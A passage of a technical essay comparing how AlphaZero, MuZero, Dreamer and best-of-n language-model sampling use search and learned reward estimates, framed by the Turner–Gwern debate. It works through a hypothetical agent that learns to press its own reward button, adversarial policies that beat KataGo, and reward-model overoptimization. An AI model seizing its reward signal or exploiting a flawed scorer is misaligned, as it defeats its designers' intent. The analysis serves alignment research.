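This is the PUCT rule. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times simulations have taken it, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the opponent's side, so a line of play keeps a high average only if it does well against good replies.

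In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training and chose each move with probability proportional to its visit count. In matches, it played the most-visited move. It won 28 games against the chess program Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, while examining 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

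Stockfish used traditional minimax search, which assumes each side plays the move with the best evaluation and carries a single evaluation back to the current position. As in Q-learning, choosing the best evaluation tends to select the largest errors. AlphaZero instead averages the evaluations below each move, and Silver and colleagues argue that errors in a large part of the tree then tend to cancel out.

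The training data come from games that the program plays against itself. For each position, the program stores the search's visit fractions π and the final result z, then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term trains the value to predict the result. The second trains the move probabilities p to match the search, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

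AlphaZero therefore trains its move probabilities to imitate the search. The multiplier in the update is the fraction of simulations that took the move, where a policy-gradient method would use a reward or an advantage. If most simulations took a move and the program later loses, the update still shifts the network towards that move. Losing the game lowers the value estimates, which can change the moves that later searches select, so reward shapes the policy through the search rather than by directly reinforcing the moves that preceded it.

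### A capture that loses

Search can lead the program to choose a different move from the one the network rates highest. Suppose the program can capture a piece or make a quiet move. Either way, the opponent has one legal reply, the program has one legal move after that, and the game ends. The network gives 0.4 to the positions after the capture and 0.1 to those after the quiet move, but the capture loses (−1) and the quiet move wins (+1). The network's move probabilities are 60% for the capture and 40% for the quiet move, and c = 1. An untried move starts with an average of 0, and ties go to the capture.

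| Simulations so far | Visits to capture | Average for capture | Visits to quiet move | Average for quiet move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 3 | −0.07 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 3 | −0.07 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 3 | −0.07 | 4 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 3 | −0.07 | 7 | 0.74 |
| 800 | 9 | −0.69 | 791 | 1.00 |

The first two simulations follow the capture and return the network's estimate of 0.4. The third reaches the end of that line and returns −1, which pulls the average below zero. The search then switches to the quiet move and finds the win on its third visit there. After ten simulations, the capture has 30% of the visits and the quiet move has 70%. These fractions become the training target for the network, which had assigned the moves 60% and 40%.

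After only five simulations, the capture would still have the most visits, and the program would play it and lose. If the game lasted another forty moves with many choices at each one, even ten simulations would not reach the end of the game. The search would then be comparing values of about 0.4 and 0.1, and would have no evidence that the first was wrong.

### How strong the network is without search

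AlphaZero generalized an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network with and without search. They measured strength in Elo points, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
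| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, the network played the move it gave the highest probability, and it was nearly as strong as a program that had beaten a professional. Search with five seconds per move added 2,130 rating points, enough that the network alone would almost never win a game against the full program. According to *truth from zero* (2017), the full program was rated over 1,500 points above the best human players, which would put the network alone several hundred points below them.

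These ratings compare play with search to play without it. They do not show how much of the added strength comes from finding actual game results and how much comes from looking a few moves ahead and running the network again. The network's own strength also comes from search, because it learned to imitate search in 29 million games.

### The button inside the simulator

Suppose the agent with the reward button chooses by MCTS, and its simulator includes the button and the reward of 10 for pressing it. The network's probabilities match the starting policy, which gives pressing 1%. With c = 1, the search would first simulate a press after about 10,100 simulations, so a search limited to 800 would never simulate one.

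In self-play training, DeepMind adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the current position so that the search may try any move. Suppose the noise raises the probability of pressing to 6% and lowers the others to 56% and 38%. The search first tries pressing after 297 simulations, gets a reward of 10, and presses the button in every remaining simulation. After 800 simulations, pressing has 63% of the visits and tidying has 36%. The network then learns to give pressing a probability of 63%, although the agent has never pressed the button outside the simulator.

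The search can find the reward without a real press or generalization from other buttons, whereas policy gradients and Q-learning need one or the other. Keeping the button out of reach during early training therefore gives no protection if the simulator contains it. But people wrote AlphaZero's simulator, and a designer who regarded the reward of 10 as a malfunction would probably have left it out of the rules. The search would then find no reward for pressing the button.

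### Gwern and Turner on AlphaZero

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, has argued with Turner online about whether AlphaZero optimizes reward. Gwern points out that MCTS is asymptotically optimal, which means that with enough simulations it converges on the best move in the true game tree. Every line of play then ends in an actual game result, and errors in the network's estimates no longer affect the choice of move. He calls the network a cache, a store of earlier results that saves the search from recomputing them. Adding a cache to a function does not change what it computes, so in his view the whole system optimizes reward.

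He also notes that when a Go program that uses MCTS is ahead, it will give up territory to make its win safer, because the reward depends only on winning, not on the margin. When behind, it takes big risks. This is good evidence that the programs do not pursue captured stones or territory for their own sake. It doesn't show whether they pursue reward or a learned estimate of reward, since a value network trained on wins and losses would lead to the same play. KataGo, an open-source Go program, gives some weight to the score margin, so its search evaluates these trades differently.

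Turner replies that training an evaluator on reward and then searching with it does not make the whole system aim at the reward signal. The system might instead pursue something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. He accepts that a search directly over reward, such as AIXI's, would optimize reward. He cares about where most of the optimization comes from, and he thinks that in AlphaZero it does not come from search on reward. He has also said that his essay analysed only model-free methods but that its lesson extends further, so he reads his 2023 note more narrowly than it may appear.

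Another commenter distinguished direct from amortized optimization. Direct optimization searches through the options afresh for each decision, as MCTS does. Amortized optimization happens during training and produces a learned rule that can be applied without searching, such as AlphaZero's network, which is trained on the results of MCTS. Turner answered that he would call a planning agent "reward-driven" if it was effective and most of its optimization was direct. He did not count AlphaZero because it was still extremely good without MCTS.

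The AlphaGo Zero ratings support Turner's remark about the network's strength, but they don't settle how to divide the credit between the network and search. Search adds 2,130 points to the rating of the network alone, but the network also accounts for a large part of the improvement over random play. Neither comparison measures what Turner cares about, because his criterion doesn't count search over learned values as search on reward. A better experiment would run the search as usual but replace the results of finished games with the network's estimates, then measure how much strength the program loses.

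Older Go programs fit Turner's criterion better. They evaluated a position by playing quick moves to the end of the game and scoring the result, so each simulation returned actual reward, though from rather poor play. AlphaGo Fan combined these playouts with a value network. AlphaGo Zero, which was stronger, dropped the playouts, so its search used reward less directly.

A third position in the discussions is that the planner targets the learned value function. An agent usually judges imagined futures with its own value estimates, because it has no external reward function to use. On this account, AlphaZero uses actual reward only when the game is about to end. The commenter who holds this view adds that the learned values may not approach the true ones in a large world where many actions are irreversible and the agent can't explore everything.

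This description of the code is accurate for an opening position in Go, where games can last hundreds of moves and hardly any simulations reach the end. It is less accurate for a chess position with checkmate two moves away, because the search finds the checkmate and the result outweighs the network's estimates. The same program can therefore maximize learned value on move 10 and actual reward on the last few moves.

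The value network learns to predict the results of training games, which include moves that the program chose partly at random to keep exploring. In a match, the program always plays the most-visited move, so even a perfectly trained network would predict the results of a slightly weaker player than the one using it.

### How much search convergence needs

Gwern's claim about convergence is correct for a finite game with known rules, because the PUCT bonus for any neglected move keeps growing until the search tries it. However, this guarantee sets no limit on how long convergence takes. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) shows that UCT, a predecessor of PUCT, accumulates mistakes very slowly in the long run but can take an enormous amount of time to reach that stage.

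In *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, Orseau and Munos (2024) corrected those proofs and extended them to the rule that AlphaZero uses. Their example is a chain of D decisions. At each one, the agent can stop and collect a reward or continue without one. The reward for stopping is 1 − 1/D at the first decision and falls by 1/D at each later one, reaching 0 at the last. Only an agent that continues every time gets the full reward of 1. Almost all the rewards found during the search therefore favor stopping early.

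They prove that the search may need at least

$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D - 1 - 2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

simulations before it first finds the reward of 1. In this formula, c is the bonus constant multiplied by the network's probability for each action. The number is double exponential in the depth, while checking every path in a two-choice tree of that depth would take only about 2^D steps.

The proof assumes a network that gives both actions equal probability and so offers no guidance. A trained network that favoured continuing could lead the search to the end quickly. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that worst-case results like these do not explain why such searches succeed in Go with a practical number of simulations. But if the search succeeds because the network guides it well, the network does more than save time. Unlike an ordinary cache, which returns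 what the full computation would have returned, AlphaZero's network gives an estimate, even for positions that no search has visited, and with a realistic number of simulations a bad estimate can determine which move is chosen.

The revaluation test gives a mixed result for the same reason. Suppose someone reverses the scoring of finished games in the simulator, so that the loser gets +1, without any further training. In the two-move example, the capture now leads to +1 and the quiet move to −1, so the search switches to the capture and AlphaZero passes the test. In the opening, where no simulation reaches a result, it would keep choosing moves that help it win under the old rules. With unlimited search it would pass everywhere, as Gwern's account implies.

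### The defeats of KataGo

KataGo learns by a process much like AlphaZero's and plays far above human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring.

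| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 positions | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million positions | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million positions | 72% | 50 |

KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and its estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring. A team member who is a strong Go player learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of their games without computer help.

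One participant in the discussions with Gwern used these defeats as evidence that value estimates can be far from the truth even in Go, which has exact rules and no hidden information. Gwern replied that model-free systems tend to be even more vulnerable. In the table, KataGo lost every game without search and lost fewer as its search grew. This gives his claim some support, although both versions used a network trained by search. It also fits his account of search correcting the network.

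However, the correction is very slow. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and KataGo still lost nearly three-quarters of the games it played with that much search. For this class of positions, the search needed for the convergence theorem to apply is too long to run in practice.

Training did not correct the error by itself either, although KataGo's training had used the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor. Presumably neither side in its self-play games could attack a ring effectively, so the games rarely showed that a ring was weak. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of self-play games from such positions. The original adversary's win rate then fell, reaching zero in one set of 50 games. After further training, the adversary beat a retrained KataGo in 47% of games when KataGo searched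 4,096 positions per move and 17.5% when it searched 100,000. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newer adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, which searched 65,536 positions per move.

These games fit the view that the planner's target is the learned value function. KataGo steered towards lost positions that its network rated as nearly certain wins, as a program that maximizes the network's estimate would. Someone who holds Gwern's view can fairly reply that KataGo was still trying to win, and that it lost because it misjudged who was winning, not because it preferred rings of stones. But the estimate predicts KataGo's moves in these games much better than the reward does.

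### Which part of the dispute is verbal

Gwern and Turner disagree partly about what counts as reward. Turner lists winning among the things a system might pursue instead of the reward signal, whereas Gwern treats the result of the game as the reward. In Go, the rules give a reward of +1 exactly when the program wins, and no legal move can change the reward in any other way. AlphaZero therefore never has to choose between winning and getting reward, so we cannot tell from its games whether it is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

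Gwern and Turner also use "optimizes" differently. Gwern describes where the computation would end with unlimited search, while Turner describes what contributes most to the decisions of the program people run, so both descriptions can be true of the same program.

How often actual results, rather than the network's estimates, decide a move is an empirical question. The answer depends on the search budget, the distance to the end of the game and the opponent. The difference between maximizing the estimate and maximizing the reward hardly matters against ordinary opponents, because the estimate is good, but it decides the game against an opponent that looks for errors in the estimate.

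### AlphaProof: search that ends in a verified result

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July 2024, applies a similar method to mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an agent inspired by AlphaZero. Another AI system translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof learned through reinforcement learning to find proofs of them.

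At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it solved four, matching the score of a silver medallist. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems.

AlphaProof relies more on verified results than AlphaZero does. Early in a Go game, AlphaZero has to move before its search reaches a final result, so a wrong estimate can commit it to a losing line. AlphaProof can keep searching until Lean accepts a complete proof. If its network overrates a line of argument, the search wastes time on it. An opponent who found the equivalent of KataGo's ring could stop AlphaProof from finding a proof, but could not make Lean accept a false one.

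AlphaProof therefore comes closer than AlphaZero to Turner's condition for optimizing reward, although a learned network still guides its search. Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so if a problem is mistranslated from ordinary language into an easier formal statement, a proof of the easier statement earns the same reward.

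## MuZero and Dreamer: planning with a learned model of reward

AlphaZero and AlphaProof plan with rules that people supplied, so any final result their searches reach is correct. A robot, or a program that plays a video game from the screen, usually has no such rules. It has to learn what its actions lead to and which outcomes bring reward, so when it plans, it aims for predicted reward. DeepMind's MuZero and the Dreamer family of systems both learn to predict reward, and researchers call both model-based. But MuZero uses its predictions every time it chooses an action, while Dreamer uses them only to train a policy.

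### What MuZero learns

In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues kept AlphaZero's tree search but replaced the simulator with three learned functions. The encoder turns recent observations, such as the last 32 screens of an Atari game, into a large array of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and the predicted reward for that step. The prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value for the state.

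To train these functions, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first observation and feeds the dynamics function the five actions that followed. At each step, it trains the predicted reward to match the reward the agent received, the action probabilities to match the visit fractions recorded from the search at that moment, and the predicted value to match the return. For Atari, the return is the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of everything after them.

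Training requires MuZero's hidden state to represent only what the model needs to predict reward, value and the choice of action, so the state does not have to resemble the screen. Two screens that differ only in background colour can have the same hidden state, because the colour affects none of these three predictions.

At run time, each simulation follows a branch of imagined actions until it reaches a hidden state the search has not yet expanded. The program then scores the branch by adding up the predicted rewards and the value of the last state:

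$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r_l + \gamma^l v_l$$

Suppose a branch three steps long has predicted rewards of 0, 1 and 0 and a final value of 5. With γ = 0.997, which DeepMind used for Atari, its score is 0.997 + 4.955, or about 5.95. A second branch has predicted rewards of 1, 1 and 1 and a final value of 2, and scores about 4.97. The search favours the first branch, although its three predicted rewards add up to less. Most of that branch's score comes from the value function, which summarizes the returns the agent has had from similar states.

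MuZero set a new record on the standard benchmark of 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. It averaged zero on Montezuma's Revenge, as DQN had. A reward predictor trained only on zeros predicts zero for every plan, so the search cannot use it to choose between them.

### No predicted reward in Go

MuZero matched or slightly exceeded AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without a simulator of the rules. Reward in these games comes only at the end, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left out the training term for predicted reward, leaving only the value function to learn who is likely to win.

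Unlike AlphaZero's search, MuZero's cannot recognize a finished game, so it continues past the end and uses the network's value there too. It relies on a learned estimate even one move from checkmate. The view that a planner's target is its learned value function therefore describes MuZero's board-game search exactly, though it was only partly accurate for AlphaZero.

### Dreamer: reward in imagined experience

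Dreamer's third version, DreamerV3, consists of a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model predicts the next hidden state, the reward and whether the episode will continue (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*). Unlike MuZero's model, it also learns to reconstruct the agent's observations, so its hidden states keep information that has had no bearing on reward so far.

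The actor learns entirely from imagined experience. The training program picks a moment from recorded play and lets the actor and the world model continue from there for up to 16 steps, with the actor choosing actions and the world model supplying states and rewards. It combines the predicted rewards with the critic's predictions into an estimated return R̂, much as PPO does with actual rewards. Apart from a bonus for keeping the policy varied, the actor's update is

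$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \frac{\hat R_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}\, \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where S is the spread between high and low returns. This is REINFORCE with a critic as its baseline. An estimate of reward multiplies the change to the weights, as in PPO with λ below 1, but here the agent has never carried out the actions it reinforces.

When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples from the actor "without lookahead planning". It still runs the encoder, because the actor needs a hidden state as input, but it doesn't need the reward predictor or the critic. Dreamer therefore does only background planning. MuZero does both background and decision-time planning, since its search picks the action at run time and also provides training targets.

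With a single group of settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialized methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a series of easier tasks to train on first. This effectiveness does not show that the method would produce something closer to a reward maximizer than the CoinRun agent. A reward predictor trained on the same levels as that agent could just as well learn to respond to the end wall as to the coin, and every imagined run would then repeat the mistake. Even if the predictor had learned to recognize the coin, the actor would choose its actions without using the predictor once training ended.

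### The button in a learned model

Suppose the agent with the reward button is a Dreamer agent that has never pressed it. If its reward predictor predicts a reward of 0 for pressing, imagined presses will make pressing less likely. If the predictor has generalized from other buttons and predicts 10, imagined presses will strongly reinforce pressing. A thousand imagined decisions under the starting policy would include about ten presses, so the agent could acquire the habit of pressing the button before touching it.

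Hafner and colleagues found that a randomly initialized reward predictor and critic could predict large rewards at the start of DreamerV3's training, which could delay learning. They set the output weights of both to zero, so that the untrained reward predictor predicts zero reward for every input.

MuZero with the same faulty predictor would probably not press the button at first, because its search rarely simulates actions to which the policy gives a low probability. With DeepMind's constants and a starting policy that gives pressing a 1% probability, the search would first simulate a press after about 4,800 simulations. DeepMind used 50 per move for Atari and 800 for board games. But as in AlphaZero, random noise during training can make the search simulate a press much earlier and then choose it because of the predicted 10.

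During training, MuZero and Dreamer can both correct their reward models from experience. If an action is predicted to earn a reward but earns none, that result is stored, and later training lowers the prediction. Once training ends, the reward model stays fixed, even if its predictions are wrong.

### Dreamer 4: training without the environment

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It did not act in the game itself until it was evaluated.

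Training had three phases. First, a large transformer, the type of network used for language models, learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Next, the researchers added small output networks, called heads, that learned to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item. Finally, they froze the transformer and improved the policy head by reinforcement learning on imagined play, with a new value head as its critic.

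No real attempt could expose an error in the predicted rewards, so the design has two safeguards. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the one trained to imitate people, for much the same reason that conservative Q-learning favours actions in its dataset. The world model also learned video prediction only from a uniform sample of the recordings, because recordings selected for success would have made the imagined outcomes too optimistic.

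The policy update uses only the sign of each advantage. If the button agent expects 0.7 on average, tidying has an advantage of 0.3 and pressing has one of 9.3, but one instance of either action strengthens it equally. This removes the immediate pull of a very large reward, but not the preference for it. Suppose the agent learns to tidy 98% of the time and press 1.5% of the time. Its expected reward is then 1.13, so tidying, which earns 1, is below average and only pressing gets reinforced. The KL penalty would limit how far this goes.

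The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long episodes, each starting with no items in a new random world. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. Experienced human players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond. For comparison, the researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 model to imitate the players, and that agent made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. Imagined practice helped more with the harder items. These results show that a policy can improve through predicted reward alone, although finding a diamond in 0.7% of episodes is far from reliable play.

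Dreamer 4 chooses actions with its policy head, not by comparing predicted rewards. But the policy head receives the same transformer output as the reward head, and the second phase trained that output to support reward prediction. As with a PPO policy that shares layers with its critic, information about reward is therefore available at run time, but we cannot tell from the code alone whether the policy uses it.

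### Replacing the reward predictor

The revaluation test for systems like these is to replace the reward predictor with one that reflects the new rewards, keep all other weights fixed, and see whether their choices change.

Dreamer fails the test, which doesn't allow further training. Its actions stay the same because the actor doesn't use the predictor to choose them. If training resumed with the new predictor, the actor would learn the new best action from imagined experience, before returning to the environment. R1 has no world model, so it would have to generate new answers for a checker to score.

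MuZero's result depends on how far ahead the changed reward lies and how long the search runs. In the maze with two turns, going left and then right used to give a reward of 4 but now gives 1, so the best route is to go right twice for a reward of 3. The new predictor correctly gives 1 for going left and then right, but the value function still gives 4 for the position after a left turn and 3 for the position after a right turn. A search that looks one step ahead compares those values and goes left.

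A deeper search reaches the boxes and finds the lower reward, but the old policy slows it down. Suppose the policy gives 95% probability to its former choice at each turn, and ignore discounting. Under MuZero's search rule, the first 48 simulations all begin with a left turn, and the 49th is the first to try the right. After 50 simulations, left has 48 visits and right has two, so MuZero almost certainly goes left and fails the test. Right takes the lead after 97 simulations. After 800, it has more than 90% of the visits, and MuZero passes. These figures were calculated by hand from the search rule, not measured on a trained network.

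The search cannot account for a changed reward that lies beyond its end, because only the value function could reflect that reward, and the value function has not changed. If someone reversed the scoring in Go, AlphaZero would at least adapt near the end of the game. MuZero would not adapt at any stage, because it has no trained reward predictor to replace in Go and its value function would still rate positions by the old scoring.

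A new reward predictor is also limited to the information in the hidden state. If the designer began to reward red rooms, MuZero's encoder might already be discarding colour, because colour had never mattered before. Dreamer is less likely to have discarded it because of its reconstruction term.

### How much of MuZero's performance needs search

MuZero estimates reward at run time, which raises the question of how much worse it plays without doing so. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated three uses of MuZero's search: producing targets for the policy to imitate, choosing actions while gathering training data, and choosing actions in the final evaluation.

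The experiments covered eight tasks: three video games (Ms. Pacman, the simpler Minipacman, and Hero), three simulated control tasks (Cheetah, Humanoid and Acrobot), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small 9×9 board. In the table, 0% is the score of a randomly initialized policy and 100% is the score of full MuZero. Each figure is a median over 80 training runs, ten per task.

| Learning targets | Actions in training | Actions in evaluation | Median score |
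|---|---|---|---|
| One-step lookahead | Policy alone | Policy alone | 46.7% |
| Full search | Policy alone | Policy alone | 68.5% |
| One-step lookahead | Full search | Policy alone | 66.7% |
| Full search | Full search | Policy alone | 90.3% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

An agent that used search throughout training kept a median of 90.3% of full MuZero's score when its policy acted without search. Search helped training about equally by giving the policy better choices to imitate and by leading the agent to more useful situations. But on Hero and Minipacman, the best version used search only to gather data.

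In a separate test, Hamrick and colleagues took fully trained agents and varied only the search at evaluation. The usual amount of search improved performance by 7.4 percentage points compared with no search. Search at evaluation was clearly important in only two tasks, Go and Acrobot, and this test left out Go. In Acrobot, the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright and balance it, and it gets reward only near the upright position.

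The original MuZero experiments show a similar contrast. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that playing strength kept rising as search time increased from 0.1 to 10 seconds per move. Across the Atari games, scores rose only slightly and levelled off at about 100 simulations, and MuZero still played well when the policy alone chose every action. Exact lookahead helps in Go because a single wrong reply can lose the game. In many Atari games, a trained policy seems to have already learned most of what a search would find.

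Even the search during training can be shallow. Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps and still got reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned Ms. Pacman effectively with six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions.

### Why breadth-first search failed

Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents a different planner, breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy's probabilities, took the highest value on each branch rather than averaging values as MuZero does, and chose the action with the highest estimate. It therefore comes closest of the variants to maximizing estimated return.

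The agent's performance collapsed with any amount of search. Sokoban has five possible actions, so five simulations are enough to try each one once and pick the highest value, but the agent still did much worse this way than with the policy alone. It also failed when the researchers replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which left the value function as the only learned part in use, so errors in the model can't explain the collapse.

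Hamrick and colleagues trace it to a mismatch between the value function and the policy. The value function was trained on situations the agent encountered, and a trained agent rarely takes actions it estimates to be bad. The value estimates for the results of those actions are therefore less reliable, and choosing the highest estimate tends to select the most inflated one.

This effect can be large. Suppose the policy's usual action is worth 0.9, which the value function estimates correctly. The other four actions are worth 0.5 each, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. Each of these worse actions then has about a 16% chance of appearing better than the usual one. With four such actions, an agent that always picks the highest estimate would choose wrongly about half the time. It would seldom finish a Sokoban puzzle, because a box pushed into a corner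 can't be moved out again.

MuZero's usual search avoids most of this because the policy's probabilities keep it close to familiar actions. Earlier theoretical work, cited in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), showed that the resulting visit counts approximately solve a regularized problem, in which the agent seeks high value but is penalized for departing from its policy. MuZero's choices therefore depend on its existing policy as well as on estimated return, and it plays much better as a result.

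### Where the learned model can be trusted

The policy also protects the search from errors in the learned model. Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They took states from the agents' own play and compared the rewards the model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions actually brought.

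For the agent's usual behaviour, the predictions were very accurate one or a few steps ahead and became worse over longer stretches. The researchers also scored every possible series of four actions (eight for the pole task) and found larger errors for those the agent was less likely to take. Models from early in training inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agents later learned, at least in the pole and landing tasks. This limits what planning can discover, because a search cannot identify a better strategy if the model predicts the wrong reward for it.

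To test how much planning the model could support by itself, He and colleagues removed the value function and scored branches by random play inside the model. They also replaced the policy's probabilities with equal ones. This search partly worked in the pole task but failed completely in the landing task and Breakout. The same search did far better when it used the true rules instead of the learned model. When they restored the policy's guidance but not the value function, planning improved somewhat on the policy in the pole and landing tasks but not in Breakout.

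However, complete MuZero agents, with their value functions, played substantially better with search than without it throughout training. This seems to conflict with the small gain of 7.4 points that Hamrick and colleagues measured. The tasks and training lengths differed, and He and colleagues suggest that search adds less once a policy is close to optimal. Their comparison may also have made the policy look weaker, because it sampled actions from its probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one. They also point out that the gain could come from the value function rather than the model. They suspect that the model mainly gives the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and is of limited use for looking ahead.

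### MuZero under Turner's criterion

Turner would call a planning agent reward-driven if most of its effective optimization came from search at run time. MuZero does not meet this standard on most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tested, since its policy alone gets about nine-tenths of the full agent's score. This is better evidence than the AlphaGo Zero ratings, which covered a single game and did not examine what search contributed during training. But the policy's share of the score does not measure its share of the optimization, because the last few points may take more planning than all the earlier ones.

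The table also supports people who disagree with Turner. The same policy falls from 90.3% to 46.7% when it is trained without full search. Much of its skill therefore comes from imitating the choices of a search that compared estimates of reward and value. Someone who counts that search as part of the agent can say that MuZero gets much of its ability from maximizing estimated return. Turner's criterion depends on when the optimization happens, which for MuZero is mostly during training.

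Go fits Turner's criterion better than the other tasks in one respect, because strong play depends heavily on search at run time. But when the original MuZero plays Go, its search uses neither predicted rewards nor actual game results. The search optimizes a learned value, which Turner did not count as search on reward.

Gwern's argument about AlphaZero is also weaker here, because it depends on searching the true game tree. MuZero searches a tree that its own network generates, so unlimited search would find the best plan according to the model, but that plan could work poorly in the real environment. In Go, the learned model was good enough that MuZero matched AlphaZero even when both searched for 10 seconds per move. On the other seven tasks, Hamrick and colleagues found that 625 simulations per move gave a median score 4.7 points lower than the usual number.

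## Language models that search against a learned scorer

Developers can add search to an existing language model, whereas MuZero was designed with search built in. They write a program that collects many candidate answers from the model, estimates the reward for each with a second network and returns the one with the highest estimate. The model still only samples words from its own probabilities, as R1 does, but the whole system now maximizes estimated reward over the candidates.

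### Best-of-n sampling

In the simplest version, best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n separate answers to a question x. A reward model r̂ scores each finished answer, and the program returns

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} \hat r(x, y_i)$$

The answer to the first two of the four questions is therefore yes. Nothing corrects the estimate at run time, because the reward model is frozen and the program gets no feedback on how good the returned answer actually was.

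Suppose the agent with the reward button uses best-of-n. Its starting policy proposes n actions, and the scorer correctly rates pressing highest. The program then presses the button whenever at least one proposal is a press:

| Proposals per decision | Chance of pressing the button |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 14.9% |
| 64 | 47.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |

The policy's own probability of pressing stays at 1% throughout. No update has ever reinforced pressing, and the agent need not have pressed before.

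Developers usually measure how far selection moves the output from the base model by the KL divergence, in units called nats when the logarithms are natural. The formula is easy to derive if no two answers get the same score. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. The program returns that answer only if the other n − 1 candidates score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned answers:

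$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 64, the formula gives 4.159 − 0.984, or about 3.17 nats. For n = 60,000, it gives only about 10 nats. The formula overstates the divergence if the model often produces the same output more than once. The button agent, for example, has only three possible actions, and its true divergence with 64 proposals is 1.76 nats.

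### Replacing the scorer

To apply the revaluation test, we replace the reward model with one that scores the button at 0 and leave the language model unchanged. With 64 proposals, the program then tidies on almost every decision. R1 fails this test on its own, but the same weights inside a best-of-n program would pass, because the program uses the current scorer to choose every answer.

The new scorer can only choose among the answers the model proposes. Selecting from n candidates can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single attempt. If the model produces a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, a best-of-64 program will return it at most 0.64% of the time, however highly the new scorer rates it. The same limit applies to a rare answer that a faulty scorer overrates.

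### Gold and proxy reward models

Choosing the output that a learned scorer rates highest tends to select outputs it overrates, just as the maximum in Q-learning tends to select overestimated actions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much damage this does as selection becomes stricter. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher in each pair. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. Then they optimized a language model's output against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and checked the results with the gold model.

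The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, these curves fit the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

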